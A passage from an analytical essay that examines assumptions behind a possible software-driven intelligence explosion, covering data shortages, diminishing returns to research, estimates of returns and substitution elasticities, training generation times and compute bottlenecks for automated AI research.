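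We have good reasons to doubt that the real world is so extreme. Gundlach and colleagues trained models with at most 29 million parameters, thousands of times smaller than leading ones, and extrapolated over at least a ten-thousandfold increase in compute. Researchers may also have found methods that suit large scale because they expected compute to grow. If compute stopped growing, they would have more reason to look for methods that work well at a fixed size, as university researchers with few chips already do. Epoch AI also notes that models improved a lot in the year to February 2026 without much growth in training compute.

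Still, software progress depends on hardware more than most forecasts assume. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) suggests that algorithmic progress might be half as fast if training compute were held fixed. That seems a reasonable central guess, though nobody has tested it at the scale of leading models. If it's right, the slowdown in spending likely in the early 2030s would slow AI through both hardware and software.

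### When the text runs out

Beren Millidge argues in *Most algorithmic progress is data progress* that much of what people call algorithmic progress is really better data. Experiments by Patel and his co-author support this for small models. GPT-2 learned from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, while newer datasets draw on the whole web and use trained classifiers to pick the most useful pages. But the gains from filtering can't continue indefinitely, because filtering only selects from existing text. It may also help large models less, since they can learn from mediocre text without losing much.

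In 2024 researchers at Epoch AI estimated that people had written about 300 trillion tokens (words or parts of words) of usable public text, and that developers would be using all of it sometime between 2026 and 2032. A simple calculation gives a date in that range. Under the Chinchilla rule, the best amount of training text grows with the square root of compute, so if compute grows fivefold each year, the amount of text should grow about 2.2-fold. Meta trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens in 2024. At that growth rate, training sets would reach 300 trillion tokens in just under four years, in early 2028.

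Developers can delay running out of text by reusing it. Niklas Muennighoff and colleagues found in 2023 that training on the same text up to four times works nearly as well as training on fresh text. At the same rate of growth, that would delay the shortage by less than two years. But companies often use up the supply sooner by training models on far more text than the Chinchilla rule recommends, because a smaller model is cheaper to run afterwards. Either way, pretraining on human text probably stops being a source of rapid growth by about 2030, although each new model can still learn from all the existing text.

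Synthetic data, which models write, can replace some of the missing text. It works well for distillation, where a weaker model learns from a better one. It is less clear how much the best model can learn from its own writing, since its mistakes go into the training data too. Patel and his co-author did not test this, but they regard it as a crucial question for pretraining.

Learning from checkable answers partly solves the problem of errors. A model attempts a problem many times, a program finds the correct attempts, and training makes the reasoning behind them more likely. This in effect turns compute into data, which can be better than anything people have written. Forethought credits reinforcement learning, which includes this method, with keeping up the pace of progress in 2025 despite the shortage of good text. The proofs of autumn 2026 showed that models can go far beyond human examples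 when a program can check their answers.

Training data is harder to replace for some kinds of work than for others. There is plenty of code to learn from, but there are few records of how a good researcher decides which experiment to run, and no program can quickly check that decision. Forethought treats missing data on particular kinds of work as a separate problem from having too little data or poor data, and considers it a plausible obstacle to automating AI research in the first place.

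Two more data problems could appear once AI does most of the research. First, developers have so far improved data quality mainly by getting closer to the best human work. To go beyond that level, AI has to create better examples from scratch, which takes more resources. Second, today's models learned about the transformer from countless tutorials, discussions and programs, and no such material would exist for an architecture that AI had just invented.

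Forethought expects both problems to slow an explosion without stopping it. If each step takes 50% longer, steps that were getting shorter will still get shorter. This assumes that the delay stays at 50%, but it will grow if each new technique is harder to learn from a few examples than the last. Forethought answers that AI researchers would find learning methods that need much less data. Humans show that such methods are possible, since most people have heard and read fewer than a billion words by the age of twenty, less than a ten-thousandth of what Llama 3 learned from. But this doesn't show that AI would find such a method early enough to matter.

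### Paul Allen's objection

In *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011), the Microsoft co-founder Paul Allen and the computer scientist Mark Greaves responded to the inventor Ray Kurzweil, who had predicted a singularity by 2045. They accepted that computers might become fast enough, but argued that a singularity would also require software as capable as the human mind. People could not write that software without first understanding, in scientific detail, how the brain produces thought. Allen and Greaves expected progress towards this understanding to slow down rather than accelerate, because the more scientists learn about a natural system as complicated as the brain, the more specialised knowledge and elaborate theories they need to learn more. They called this the "complexity brake" and concluded that the software would not be ready by 2045.

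They also considered AI that didn't copy the brain, but found the programs of the time too brittle. A program might play chess superbly but be unable to do anything else.

Developers built later AI without first understanding the mind. They choose an architecture, a training goal and the data, and training determines the rest. Neuroscientists still can't explain how people do mathematics, and developers can't fully explain how their models do it. Allen and Greaves were therefore largely right that understanding of the mind would come slowly, but wrong that software had to wait for it.

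The complexity brake could still apply to AI research itself if each improvement makes the next one harder to find, which the fifth assumption covers. Allen and Greaves also denied that software improves on a schedule the way hardware seemed to, and said that a singularity by 2045 would need breakthroughs that nobody could predict. This part of their argument has held up fairly well, because a couple of ideas produced most of the gain in algorithmic efficiency, even though the curves look smooth.

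### Whether progress needs a new paradigm

Many researchers now make a related objection, that current methods will stall until somebody finds a fundamentally different one. OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever called the years from 2020 to 2025 an age of scaling and predicted another age of research from 2026, according to *Highlights from Ilya Sutskever’s November 2025 interview* (2025). Patel (2025), in *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, pointed to the many companies that build exercises to teach models particular skills, such as using a web browser or Excel. He argued that this training would have little point if AI that learned as people do were close, since such a system could pick up those skills on the job.

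This is a fair description of what current AI lacks, but the predicted stall had not come by late 2026. In the winter of 2024–25 many people thought progress was slowing because larger pretraining runs had brought disappointing gains. Reasoning models then improved results on some science and mathematics tests by as much as using about ten times the training compute would have, according to Epoch AI. The time horizon of leading models doubled every 131 days from 2023 to the end of 2025, compared with an average of every 196 days since 2019, according to figures Tadepalli uses from the evaluation group METR. Less than a year after Sutskever's interview, AI was proving famous conjectures. Patel has since changed his mind about the pace, and wrote in November 2026 that he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years.

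Reasoning models may themselves have been a new paradigm, but that would make the objection much weaker, because they arrived before the old paradigm had stalled for long. AlexNet came in 2012, the transformer in 2017 and reasoning models in 2024. If ideas of that importance keep arriving every six years or so, there will be three or four more before 2050, even if AI doesn't speed up the search for them.

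A new paradigm could also make an explosion more sudden. Byrnes expects a paradigm that depends much less on training data and needs very little compute, so researchers could test improvements far more quickly than they can now. He thinks this would lead abruptly to superintelligence. His view is speculative, but it shows that someone can consider language models a dead end and still expect an intelligence explosion.

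Barring a disaster or a ban, software will almost certainly be better in 2050 than it is now. It's much less certain that efficiency will keep doubling every year. If people still do most of the research in the mid-2030s, compute is growing slowly, and there is little new text to train on, the chance that efficiency is taking more than a year to double is probably better than even.

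## Fifth assumption: the gains outpace diminishing returns

Each improvement in AI gives developers more research labour, because better systems get more work out of the same chips, but it also leaves fewer easy improvements to find. The fifth assumption is that the extra labour has the larger effect, so that progress speeds up once AI does the research. Research also needs experimental compute, and perhaps some work that only people can do, but this section leaves those limits to the sixth assumption and treats labour as the only input.

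### Why ideas get harder to find

Thorstad compares research to fishing in a pond that nobody restocks. The first fish are easy to catch, but the ones that remain are warier and live deeper. He thinks most research eventually gets harder in the same way, and the historical evidence supports him. In the 1950s, US regulators approved over forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s, they approved fewer than one. Rich countries raised their spending on agricultural research by over 60% between 1971 and 1991, yet growth in crop yields fell by 15%.

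Chips are the most relevant case. In *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), the economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues found that the productivity of chip research fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued only because companies kept putting more people and money into the research.

Thorstad doesn't expect automated researchers to escape diminishing returns, because the easy discoveries run out whoever makes them. They may, however, cope better than humans with the amount there is to learn, which is one reason human research slows down. He adds that even a slight decline in returns becomes severe over many rounds of improvement. If each doubling of efficiency took 10% more work than the one before, the fiftieth would take over a hundred times as much work as the first.

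The usual reply accepts all of this. A new drug doesn't add anyone to the staff of a drug company, but when AI does the research, doubling its efficiency lets the same chips run twice as many automated researchers. The fish still get harder to catch, but every good catch brings more anglers to the pond. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, estimate that full automation would let the workforce grow a hundredfold within months or years even at today's pace of efficiency gains. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much. (This is the white paper in which Hinton and others asked for ways to slow automated research.)

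Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, gives an example in which one automated researcher writes one paper a month and the first doubling of efficiency takes two papers. After two months, the same hardware can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, they need three months. If the one after that takes eighteen, four researchers need four and a half months, so progress slows. But if the second doubling takes only three papers and the third four and a half, those doublings take one and a half months and then just over one, so progress speeds up.

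Research gets harder as AI improves, but progress still accelerates if each doubling of AI capability takes less than twice as much work as the last. If it takes more than twice as much, progress fades.

### The condition for acceleration

Most models of the feedback loop start from an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995 to explain growth in whole economies:

dA/dt = δ · L^λ · A^(1−β)

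A is the level of technology, which here means software efficiency, and dA/dt is the rate at which it improves. L is the amount of research labour, and δ is a constant for how productive each researcher is.

The exponent λ describes what happens when more researchers work at the same time. They duplicate each other's work and have to coordinate, so λ is normally at most 1. If it is 0.6, twice as many researchers make only about 1.5 times as much progress. The exponent β describes how quickly ideas get harder to find, which is easier to see after dividing both sides by A:

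growth rate of A = δ · L^λ · A^(−β)

If the number of researchers stays the same, growth slows as A rises. With β at 0.4, each doubling of efficiency cuts the growth rate by 24%. Thorstad's pond analogy describes this case, and such an economy keeps growing only if it keeps adding researchers.

Now suppose AI does all the research. With a stock of compute C, the amount of labour is L = C·A, because doubling the efficiency of the software doubles the number of researchers the chips can run. Substituting this for L gives:

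growth rate of A = δ · C^λ · A^(λ−β)

If C is fixed, growth speeds up as A rises when λ is larger than β, is exponential when the two are equal, and slows down when β is larger. The returns to research effort, r, are λ divided by β, so progress accelerates when r is above 1.

Researchers can estimate r before AI has automated anything. If labour and efficiency have both been growing steadily, the growth of labour must have just offset the increasing difficulty. In that case r equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of labour. A field with 10% more researchers and 15% more efficiency each year has an r of about 1.5.

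*The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Toby Ord, 2026) uses r for a different quantity, the exponent 1 + λ − β. With λ at 0.6 and β at 0.4, Ord's r is 1.2, while the r in this section is 1.5. Both pass 1 at the same point, but their values aren't otherwise comparable.

### Two cases with the same start

Suppose λ is 0.6 and the first doubling of efficiency takes eight months, close to the historical rate for pretraining. The table compares a β of 0.4 with a β of 0.8.

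| Doubling | β = 0.4 (r = 1.5) | β = 0.8 (r = 0.75) |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 8.0 months | 8.0 months |
| 2nd | 7.0 months | 9.2 months |
| 3rd | 6.1 months | 10.6 months |
| 5th | 4.6 months | 13.9 months |
| 10th | 2.3 months | 27.9 months |
| First ten together | 46 months | 161 months |

With β at 0.4, each doubling takes 0.87 times as long as the last. The doubling times add up to about 62 months, at which point efficiency in the model becomes infinite. Progress reaches ten times its starting pace after about 56 months, so nearly all the acceleration comes in the last six months.

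With β at 0.8, each doubling takes 1.15 times as long as the last, so progress slows but never stops. Ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient and take a little over thirteen years. If AI took over all the research in 2030, the software would reach that level before 2050 even with progress slowing.

### What the estimates say

The chip figures that Thorstad uses against the singularity hypothesis imply a high r. Under Moore's law, the number of transistors on a chip doubled about 21 times between 1971 and 2014. If research productivity fell eighteenfold while the pace held steady, research effort must have risen eighteenfold, or about four doublings. Each doubling of effort therefore produced roughly five doublings of the transistor count, so r can be far above 1 even when ideas get much harder to find.

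This doesn't settle the question for AI because, as Chan and colleagues point out, Bloom's measure of effort includes money for equipment as well as people. Automated researchers would add labour without adding laboratories, so the relevant r is lower. Transistor counts are also a different kind of thing from software.

*Estimating Idea Production* (Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho, 2024) compares several ways to estimate r for software. The simplest is to divide the two growth rates. With better data, researchers can fit Jones's equation statistically and allow for random fluctuations and sudden jumps. The paper uses the chess program Stockfish as one of its cases because the developers' progress since 2013 is easy to measure. That progress includes a jump in 2020, when they added a neural network.

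*The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) applies a similar method to language models, computer vision and reinforcement learning. It uses the number of papers published in each field as a stand-in for research effort and compares this with estimates of how fast efficiency had grown. According to Chan and colleagues, its central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9, with the highest for language models.

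| Field | Central estimate of r | 90% range | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Language models | About 1.9 | 1.07 to 3.21 | Ho and Whitfill |
| Computer vision | 1.4 | 0.8 to 2.4 | Epoch AI, in Forethought |
| Reinforcement learning (data efficiency) | 1.6 | – | Epoch AI, in Forethought |
| Computer chess | 0.8 | – | Epoch AI, in Forethought |
| Linear programming | 1.1 | – | Epoch AI, in Forethought |
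| Solvers for logic puzzles (Boolean satisfiability) | 3.5 | – | Epoch AI, in Forethought |
| Algorithms in general | About 4, very rough | – | Forethought |

Most of these estimates are above 1. The exception is chess, which has some of the best data. In Ho and Whitfill's other two fields, the 90% ranges extend below 1, to 0.73 in one and 0.38 in the other.

The figure of 4 for algorithms in general deserves the least weight. It comes from dividing a typical efficiency gain of 28% a year by a 7% growth rate in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. Few of those programmers and graduates were trying to invent faster algorithms.

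Forethought starts from the estimates for efficiency and raises them, because post-training and running models faster multiply the gains from better training. This might double r, and new capabilities might double it again, giving a best guess of 1 to 4. Forethought then lowers the range to between 0.5 and 2 to account for fixed hardware, since past software progress benefited from growing compute. The directions of these adjustments are reasonable, but their sizes are guesses, and together they are as large as the differences they are meant to settle.

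*How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (Davidson and Houlden, 2025) simulates what happens after full automation, holding compute constant and letting research labour grow in proportion to the level of software, as in the derivation above. This model and Eth and Davidson's report both rely heavily on the same earlier estimates from Epoch AI. Ho and Whitfill also wrote for Epoch AI and used its methods. The agreement among these sources is therefore much weaker evidence than agreement among independent measurements would be.

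### Why the data are weak

Ho and Whitfill acknowledge that counting language papers leaves out ideas from other fields, such as the transformer's "residual connections", shortcuts between layers that researchers developed for computer vision. Counting every computer vision paper would be no better, because most of them did nothing for language models. If effort grew more slowly in the omitted fields than in language research, the true r would be higher than the estimate.

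They also tried a measure that does not use paper counts. From 2022 to 2025, OpenAI's spending on compute grew about 3.7-fold a year and its staff about 2.3-fold, while training efficiency across the field grew about threefold. With compute weighted two-thirds and staff one-third, as their shares of research spending suggest, r is about 0.96. This is below the threshold and half the estimate from counting papers, which was above it.

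The figure is also only as reliable as the estimate of software progress behind it. The same calculation would give 0.6 if efficiency had grown twofold a year instead of threefold, and 2.0 if it had grown tenfold. All three rates fall within the range of published estimates, so anyone unsure how fast software improves has to be nearly as unsure about r.

Statistical methods can't easily make up for the limits of the data. Erdil and colleagues report that often no measure of research effort explains progress significantly better than assuming that effort makes no difference. Effort obviously does matter, but the number of researchers and the level of efficiency have both grown fairly smoothly, and two smooth curves contain little information about how one affects the other. The answer can also change depending on whether effort is measured narrowly or broadly. In a new field, the number of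 people on the leading projects may grow far faster than the number in the wider field because it starts so low.

Chan and colleagues describe a bias that probably makes the existing estimates too high. Compute and research effort grew together, so some of the progress attributed to researchers in these estimates came from larger experiments or from methods that work only at large scale. With a fixed stock of chips, r would be lower. But most estimates cover only pretraining, and including gains from post-training and better tools would raise r.

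Another problem is that the estimates of r for AI mostly use the efficiency of training for A. The equation L = C·A is exactly right if A is the efficiency of running a finished model, because halving the compute each AI researcher needs doubles the number that can run on the same hardware. But more efficient training gives developers a more capable system rather than more copies of the old one, and nobody knows how many ordinary researchers one better researcher is worth.

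Talent could matter far more than the model allows. Tadepalli objects that in models of this kind, enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT models. If so, new capabilities would strengthen the feedback loop more than extra copies would. But Ho and Whitfill point out that intelligence has plausibly grown much more slowly than efficiency, so an estimate of r based on intelligence might be lower.

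Thorstad raises a related doubt, citing work by Neil Thompson and colleagues which found that exponential growth in compute brought only linear gains in areas such as chess, Go and weather prediction. But as with Chalmers's proportionality thesis, the result depends partly on the scale. Ord explains that a chess rating is essentially the logarithm of a player's strength. A program that gains 100 points a year therefore improves linearly in rating, while its odds against a fixed opponent grow 1.8-fold a year. Neither scale measures how much more research a better system would do.

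Finally, economists have tested Jones's equation where inputs and outputs grow by a few percent a year. An intelligence explosion would multiply the workforce by hundreds or thousands in a year. With enough researchers, the equation allows unlimited progress in five minutes, which is absurd because some discoveries have to come before others. Cunningham and colleagues say that returns outside steady growth still need to be measured. Ho and Whitfill would like to see experiments, such as randomly assigning research teams different amounts of compute and comparing how much they discover.

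### How quickly progress would accelerate

Chan and colleagues use these estimates to work out a timetable. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates average 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β across the three fields, so λ − β is 0.39 and each doubling of efficiency takes 76% as long as the last. If the first doubling takes 4.5 months, as a recent estimate for training efficiency suggests, the pace of progress rises tenfold within about seventeen months, and a year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take about five weeks.

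The weak point in this calculation is the λ value of 1.40. It implies that doubling the number of researchers would more than double the rate of progress, although people who use Jones's equation normally assume that extra researchers get in each other's way. Ho and Whitfill call this unrealistic. They hope that the ratio of λ to β is reliable even though the data can't identify each exponent separately.

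But r determines only whether progress accelerates. How fast it accelerates depends on the difference λ − β, which can vary widely for the same r. With Chan and colleagues' ratio of about 1.4 and first doubling of 4.5 months, the tenfold speedup takes 23 months if λ is 1 and 37 months if λ is 0.6. Both times are short compared with the years left before 2050, so they could be wrong by a factor of two without much effect on whether the speedup happens by then, as long as r stays above 1.

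### Whether r would stay high for long enough

Thorstad's best argument is that r may not stay high. He accepts that research can have constant or even increasing returns for a while, but points out that evidence from one period doesn't show that they will last. In 1960 Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a curve to the growth of the world's population, which had been accelerating for centuries. The curve reached infinity on 13 November 2026. On that day about 8.3 billion people were alive, because growth had started to slow within about a decade of the forecast.

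Software efficiency also has a limit. Any useful work takes some computation, so r must eventually fall below 1 and finally to zero. The question is whether this happens before or after an intelligence explosion.

A small rise in β could be enough to prevent an explosion. In the table's accelerating case, λ is 0.6 and β is 0.4. If β rises by 0.02 with every doubling of efficiency, it equals λ after ten doublings and the acceleration ends. By then, the software is a thousand times as efficient as at the start, but progress is only about twice as fast. An r of 1.5 at full automation would therefore not guarantee an explosion.

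How much efficiency must improve also depends on λ − β. To make progress ten times as fast, efficiency has to rise about 370-fold if λ − β is 0.39, but 100,000-fold if it is 0.2. Human learning gives a rough idea of what is possible. If the first system able to do all AI research takes 10²⁷ operations to train, and a person learns with about 10²⁴, then matching human efficiency would be a thousandfold gain. That is enough for Chan and colleagues' tenfold speedup, at 0.39, but not for the one in the table, at 0.2, which would require training a hundred times as efficient as a human's.

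The human brain is unlikely to be the most efficient learner possible, so there may be much more room for improvement than this. Forethought also notes that r is more likely to be above 1 if full automation comes soon, because people will have had less time to make the easier improvements. This weakens the case for an explosion that starts in the 2040s. Fifteen more years of ordinary progress would bring better AI, but might use up many of the improvements that a feedback loop could have made quickly.

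Thorstad concedes that diminishing returns may not be a severe threat to research that goes only "a hop, skip or a jump" beyond what people know. He is arguing against the claim that AI will keep accelerating until it is many orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. A tenfold speedup lasting a year or two would fit a decade or more of progress into that time and still leave AI far short of that level. His argument is therefore much stronger against the most extreme forecasts than against an intelligence explosion in the sense that matters here.

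### Generation time and mathematical singularities

When λ is greater than β, Jones's equation leads to a mathematical singularity. Ord argues that this comes partly from treating improvement as continuous, as though every tiny gain went straight back into research. But a developer has to design, train and test a new system before it can help build the next, so the generation time is never zero.

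Suppose there is a very strong feedback loop, in which the gain in each round equals the square of the current level. Starting from 1, the level rises to 2, 6, 42, 1,806 and 3,263,442. If a round takes six months, the level passes three million after two and a half years but stays finite however many rounds follow. The continuous version of the same rule reaches infinity after six months, because removing the delay allows infinitely many rounds of improvement in the time a real developer would need for one.

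Ord proves that a loop with separate rounds has a singularity only if it meets two conditions, and that together they are sufficient:

1. The Zeno condition: generation times shrink so quickly that infinitely many rounds fit into a finite time. Rounds of 1, ½, ¼ and ⅛ of a year and so on meet the condition, because they add up to two years. Rounds of 1, ½, ⅓ and ¼ of a year don't, because their sum grows without limit.
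2. The boundlessness condition: the level of AI eventually passes every finite value. Adding the same amount in every round is enough.

Far exceeding one condition can't make up for failing the other. No gain per generation is large enough to produce a singularity if generation times have a minimum, but even modest gains are enough if those times shrink quickly enough. A singularity therefore depends much more on shortening the generations than on increasing the gain from each one.

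In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described the series that Yudkowsky later used, in which doublings of computing speed take two years, one year, half a year and so on. The series meets Ord's first condition because each doubling takes half as long as the last, but real chip factories couldn't keep halving the time.

Now suppose no generation can take less than three months. The first four doublings take two years, one year, six months and three months, and every later one takes three months. There is no singularity, but after ten years speed has doubled 29 times and risen more than 500-million-fold. At the original rate, it would have risen 32-fold.

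### How short a generation could get

Some loops that could improve AI are already very short. A system can rewrite the instructions and tools around a language model in seconds, while better pretraining takes months and a successor to today's lithography machines could take decades. Ord expects the short loops to run out of improvements quickly unless the slower ones also make progress, because an unchanged model limits what better instructions can achieve.

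Training is probably the most important delay for a software-driven explosion, because a leading model can take three months or more to train. Forethought suggests using part of each efficiency gain to shorten training. If training became 30 times as efficient, a developer could finish in a third of the time and still have a tenfold gain left for a more capable model. Cutting a ninety-day run to one day would use up a ninetyfold gain, or between six and seven doublings. That is a considerable amount, but software that improved as fast as Chan and colleagues suggest could provide it.

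Eth and Davidson conclude that training time would probably delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Ord agrees that developers could shorten the loop a great deal but thinks each part of it must take some minimum time. Both can be right, since only a singularity requires generation times to approach zero. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) uses a different model and reaches a similar conclusion: once research is fast enough, the length of the development cycle limits acceleration. In that model, companies that share improvements can also start a self-amplifying loop together even if none of them could alone, so estimates from a single company may understate the chance of such a loop.

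### Fast growth without a singularity

Ord thinks an explosion could plausibly have several phases. As AI takes over more research, each round of improvement takes less time and progress speeds up. When the rounds can't get any shorter, AI keeps improving by a constant percentage each round, which is exponential growth at a much higher rate than before. Eventually the improvements run out and progress levels off. The acceleration in this account is temporary, but years of advances could still arrive within months.

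This also makes an explosion harder to recognise from early data. If AI improved by 10% one month, 20% the next and 30% the month after, and its growth rate kept rising by ten percentage points a month, it would never reach a singularity, although Jones's equation would suggest that one was coming. Ord concludes that nobody can confirm or rule out a singularity from measurements over a limited period without strong assumptions about what happens later. An r above 1 is some evidence that progress will keep accelerating, but it matters just as much whether r is falling and how far the generation time can shrink.

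Progress could become very fast even if r were below 1 from the start. The first systems able to do all AI research would add the equivalent of a huge number of researchers at once. Forethought roughly guesses that this would cut the time for software efficiency to double from about six months to one or two. With an r of 0.7 and a first doubling of one month, efficiency would rise about thirtyfold in just under a year before slowing down. If efficiency instead doubled steadily every eight months, the same gain would take more than three years.

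An intelligence explosion could happen without the fifth assumption, but it would be shorter and smaller. If research needed only labour, r would have perhaps a 60% chance of being above 1 when AI took over the work. The chance that it would stay there long enough to make progress ten times as fast is lower, perhaps 45%. A mathematical singularity is far less likely than either, and the date of an explosion doesn't depend on one.

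## Sixth assumption: no other input holds research back

Besides labour, AI research needs chips to run experiments, people to do whatever AI can't, and time for training runs and tests to finish. If AI multiplied the labour a thousandfold and nothing else changed, research would speed up by less than a thousandfold, and perhaps hardly at all.

Suppose that testing one idea occupies one researcher and 100 chips for a week. A company with 50 researchers and 5,000 chips can test 50 ideas a week. If AI gives the company the equivalent of 5,000 researchers, it can still test only 50 ideas a week, because every chip is already in use. The extra researchers help only if they can make better use of the chips, for example by choosing better ideas or designing tests that need fewer chips.

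The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures how easily they can do that. Economists usually write it into a formula like this one:

research = [γ · K^ρ + (1 − γ) · L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

K is compute for experiments, L is labour, and γ is the weight on compute. The table gives the amount of research relative to the start if compute stays fixed and the two inputs have equal weight.

| Elasticity (σ) | 10 times the labour | 100 times | 1,000 times | Unlimited labour |
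|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.8 | 2.7 | 5.3 | 8.3 | 16 |
| 1 | 3.2 | 10 | 32 | No limit |
| 2 | 4.3 | 30 | 266 | No limit |

If the elasticity is below 1, adding labour can speed up research only to a limit. At 0.8, that limit is sixteen times the original pace, which is high enough to fit years of research into months. An elasticity slightly below 1 therefore rules out endless acceleration but not an intelligence explosion.

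The right-hand columns matter most, because full automation would add an enormous amount of labour. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens a day, and that a model uses roughly half a million on a task that takes a researcher a day. That is equivalent to the work of 20 million researchers, to within a factor of ten, while the leading companies employ thousands. The estimate assumes that expert-level systems would cost no more to run than today's and that the company would use all its chips for research.

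### Compute for experiments

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first attempt to measure σ for AI research. They collected 27 yearly observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Their method assumes that each company buys the mix of staff and compute that gets its research done most cheaply. If staff and compute replace each other easily, a company will move strongly towards whichever gets cheaper. If it needs them in fixed proportions, prices won't affect the mix. This gives an equation they could fit to the data:

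ln(K/H) = constant + σ · ln(w/p)

K is research compute, H is the number of employees, w is their average wage, and p is the price of compute. Compute became far cheaper relative to staff over the decade, and the companies used far more of it per employee. The best-fitting σ is 2.58, which means that when staff become twice as expensive relative to compute, a company uses about six times as much compute per employee. On this estimate, a lack of chips would not stop an explosion.

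However, the companies' models also grew enormously over the decade. If researchers have to test ideas at close to the size of the leading models, their progress depends on how many tests of that size they can run. So Whitfill and Wu tried a second version in which the input is research compute divided by training compute. Each near-frontier experiment became more expensive even relative to wages, because models grew faster than chip prices fell, yet the companies didn't shift their spending back towards staff. This version estimates σ at −0.10. The model doesn't allow negative values, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, which would mean that research needs staff and experiments in fixed proportions.

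The two results have opposite implications. The conditions for an explosion with fixed chips after full automation are given below. They use the notation of the fifth assumption, where λ measures how well extra researchers work in parallel and β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find.

| Elasticity | Condition for an explosion | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Above 1 | λ > β | The returns to research effort, r, exceed 1 |
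| Exactly 1 | (1 − γ)λ > β | r exceeds 1/(1 − γ) |
| Below 1 | β < 0 | Ideas get easier to find as software improves |

Whitfill and Wu consider the last condition implausible, because if it held, a fixed number of human researchers could produce an explosion without any help from AI. The middle case also requires a high r. If compute has a weight of two-thirds, which is the figure Ho and Whitfill use for its share of research spending, r has to exceed 3, but their central estimate of r for language models is only about 1.9.

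Neither value of σ is very reliable. The weakest input is research compute, which companies don't publish. Whitfill and Wu took a news report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research compute as on training compute in 2024, and applied that ratio to all four companies in every year. In the second version, this effectively assumes that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the data can't be used to estimate how companies responded when it did change. The same training figures also appear on both sides of the equation, which is probably why it fits so well. The only thing left to estimate is how staff numbers moved with prices.

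The other data are also rough. The staff counts mix researchers with salespeople, many of the wages come from job advertisements and websites such as Glassdoor, and Whitfill and Wu had to guess which chips each company used. When they calculated the price of compute differently, the first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89. They describe the results of their checks as qualitatively similar, but 0.89 is below the threshold of 1 and 2.58 is above it. With data only from 2020 onwards, the first estimate was 1.49, and its margin of error included 1. The second estimate stayed near or below zero in every check, but all the checks relied on the same assumed link between research and training compute.

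The past is also an imperfect guide because the mix of inputs would be different. Between 2014 and 2024, labour and compute both grew, and compute grew faster. In a software-driven explosion, labour would grow a thousandfold while compute barely grew. Companies that found good uses for more chips per person may not be able to use that much extra labour well with almost the same number of chips.

### Whether experiments have to be large

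The disagreement between the two estimates is about how much researchers can learn from small experiments. If they can test an idea at a thousandth of the leading models' scale and correctly predict how it will work at full size, they can run a thousand tests with the compute needed for one at full size. Whitfill and Wu include this multiplier in their model, but it doesn't affect the condition for an explosion if it stays fixed. To affect it, the multiplier would have to keep growing, so AI would have to keep getting better at predicting large-scale results from small experiments.

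Researchers already do this to some extent. Chan and colleagues point to scaling laws, the formulas that predict a large model's performance from that of a series of small ones. The transformer's advantage over the LSTM is also fairly encouraging. It grew with scale, so a single small test would have missed most of it, but comparing small models of several sizes could have revealed the trend. Other ideas might fail only above a certain size, with no sign of the problem in small tests.

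Developers could also change how they divide their chips between research and training. If a company uses one unit of compute for research and three for training, it has enough research compute for a third of a full-sized experiment, meaning one that uses as much compute as the training run. If it reverses the split, it can run three full-sized experiments, a ninefold increase. Its leading model would then get a third of the training compute, which about a year of software progress could make up for at recent rates. A company can make this change only once, but a ninefold increase in experiments would matter a great deal to an explosion that needs to last only a year or two.

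Better software makes experiments cheaper. But if it makes the leading model cheaper to train by the same proportion, and the company spends the saving on training a more capable one, the next round of full-sized experiments costs as much as the last. The saving relieves the bottleneck only if the company keeps some of it for research. Some improvements, such as a way to get mathematically the same result in fewer steps, need almost no experiments. Abundant AI labour should find more of these, though nobody knows how many there are.

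### Tasks that only people can do

Most estimates of the feedback loop start when AI does all the research. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organisation GovAI, instead models the years before that, when AI can do some research tasks but not others. One task can't easily replace another. For example, writing twice as much code doesn't remove the need to decide what the code should test.

In this model, AI improves in capability, which is the share of research tasks it can do at all, and in efficiency, which is how much of that work it does per chip. Doing a task better also counts as efficiency. An explosion requires both to improve fast enough, and progress in one can't make up for too little progress in the other.

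If only efficiency improved, people would become the bottleneck. Suppose AI can do 90% of the work instantly and for free, and the tasks have to be done in fixed proportions. People would then spend all their time on the remaining 10%, so research could be at most ten times as fast as before. Economists call this the Baumol effect. If the tasks could partly replace one another, with an elasticity of substitution of 0.61 (the value Tadepalli takes from Epoch AI's GATE model), research could be at most about 370 times as fast.

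If AI improved only in the range of tasks it can do, the supply of AI labour would limit research. Suppose a company's chips can run enough AI to do the work of 10,000 researchers. When AI learns to do more kinds of tasks, the same labour is spread over more work. Even if AI could do every task, the company could never do more research than 10,000 researchers and its human staff could do together, and a workforce of fixed size makes slower progress as ideas get harder to find.

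An explosion therefore requires each doubling of cumulative research effort to more than double both the supply of AI labour and the ceiling that the human-only tasks impose. Tadepalli calls the number of times these double, per doubling of effort, the efficiency returns and the capability returns respectively. Whether progress keeps accelerating depends on the smaller of the two.

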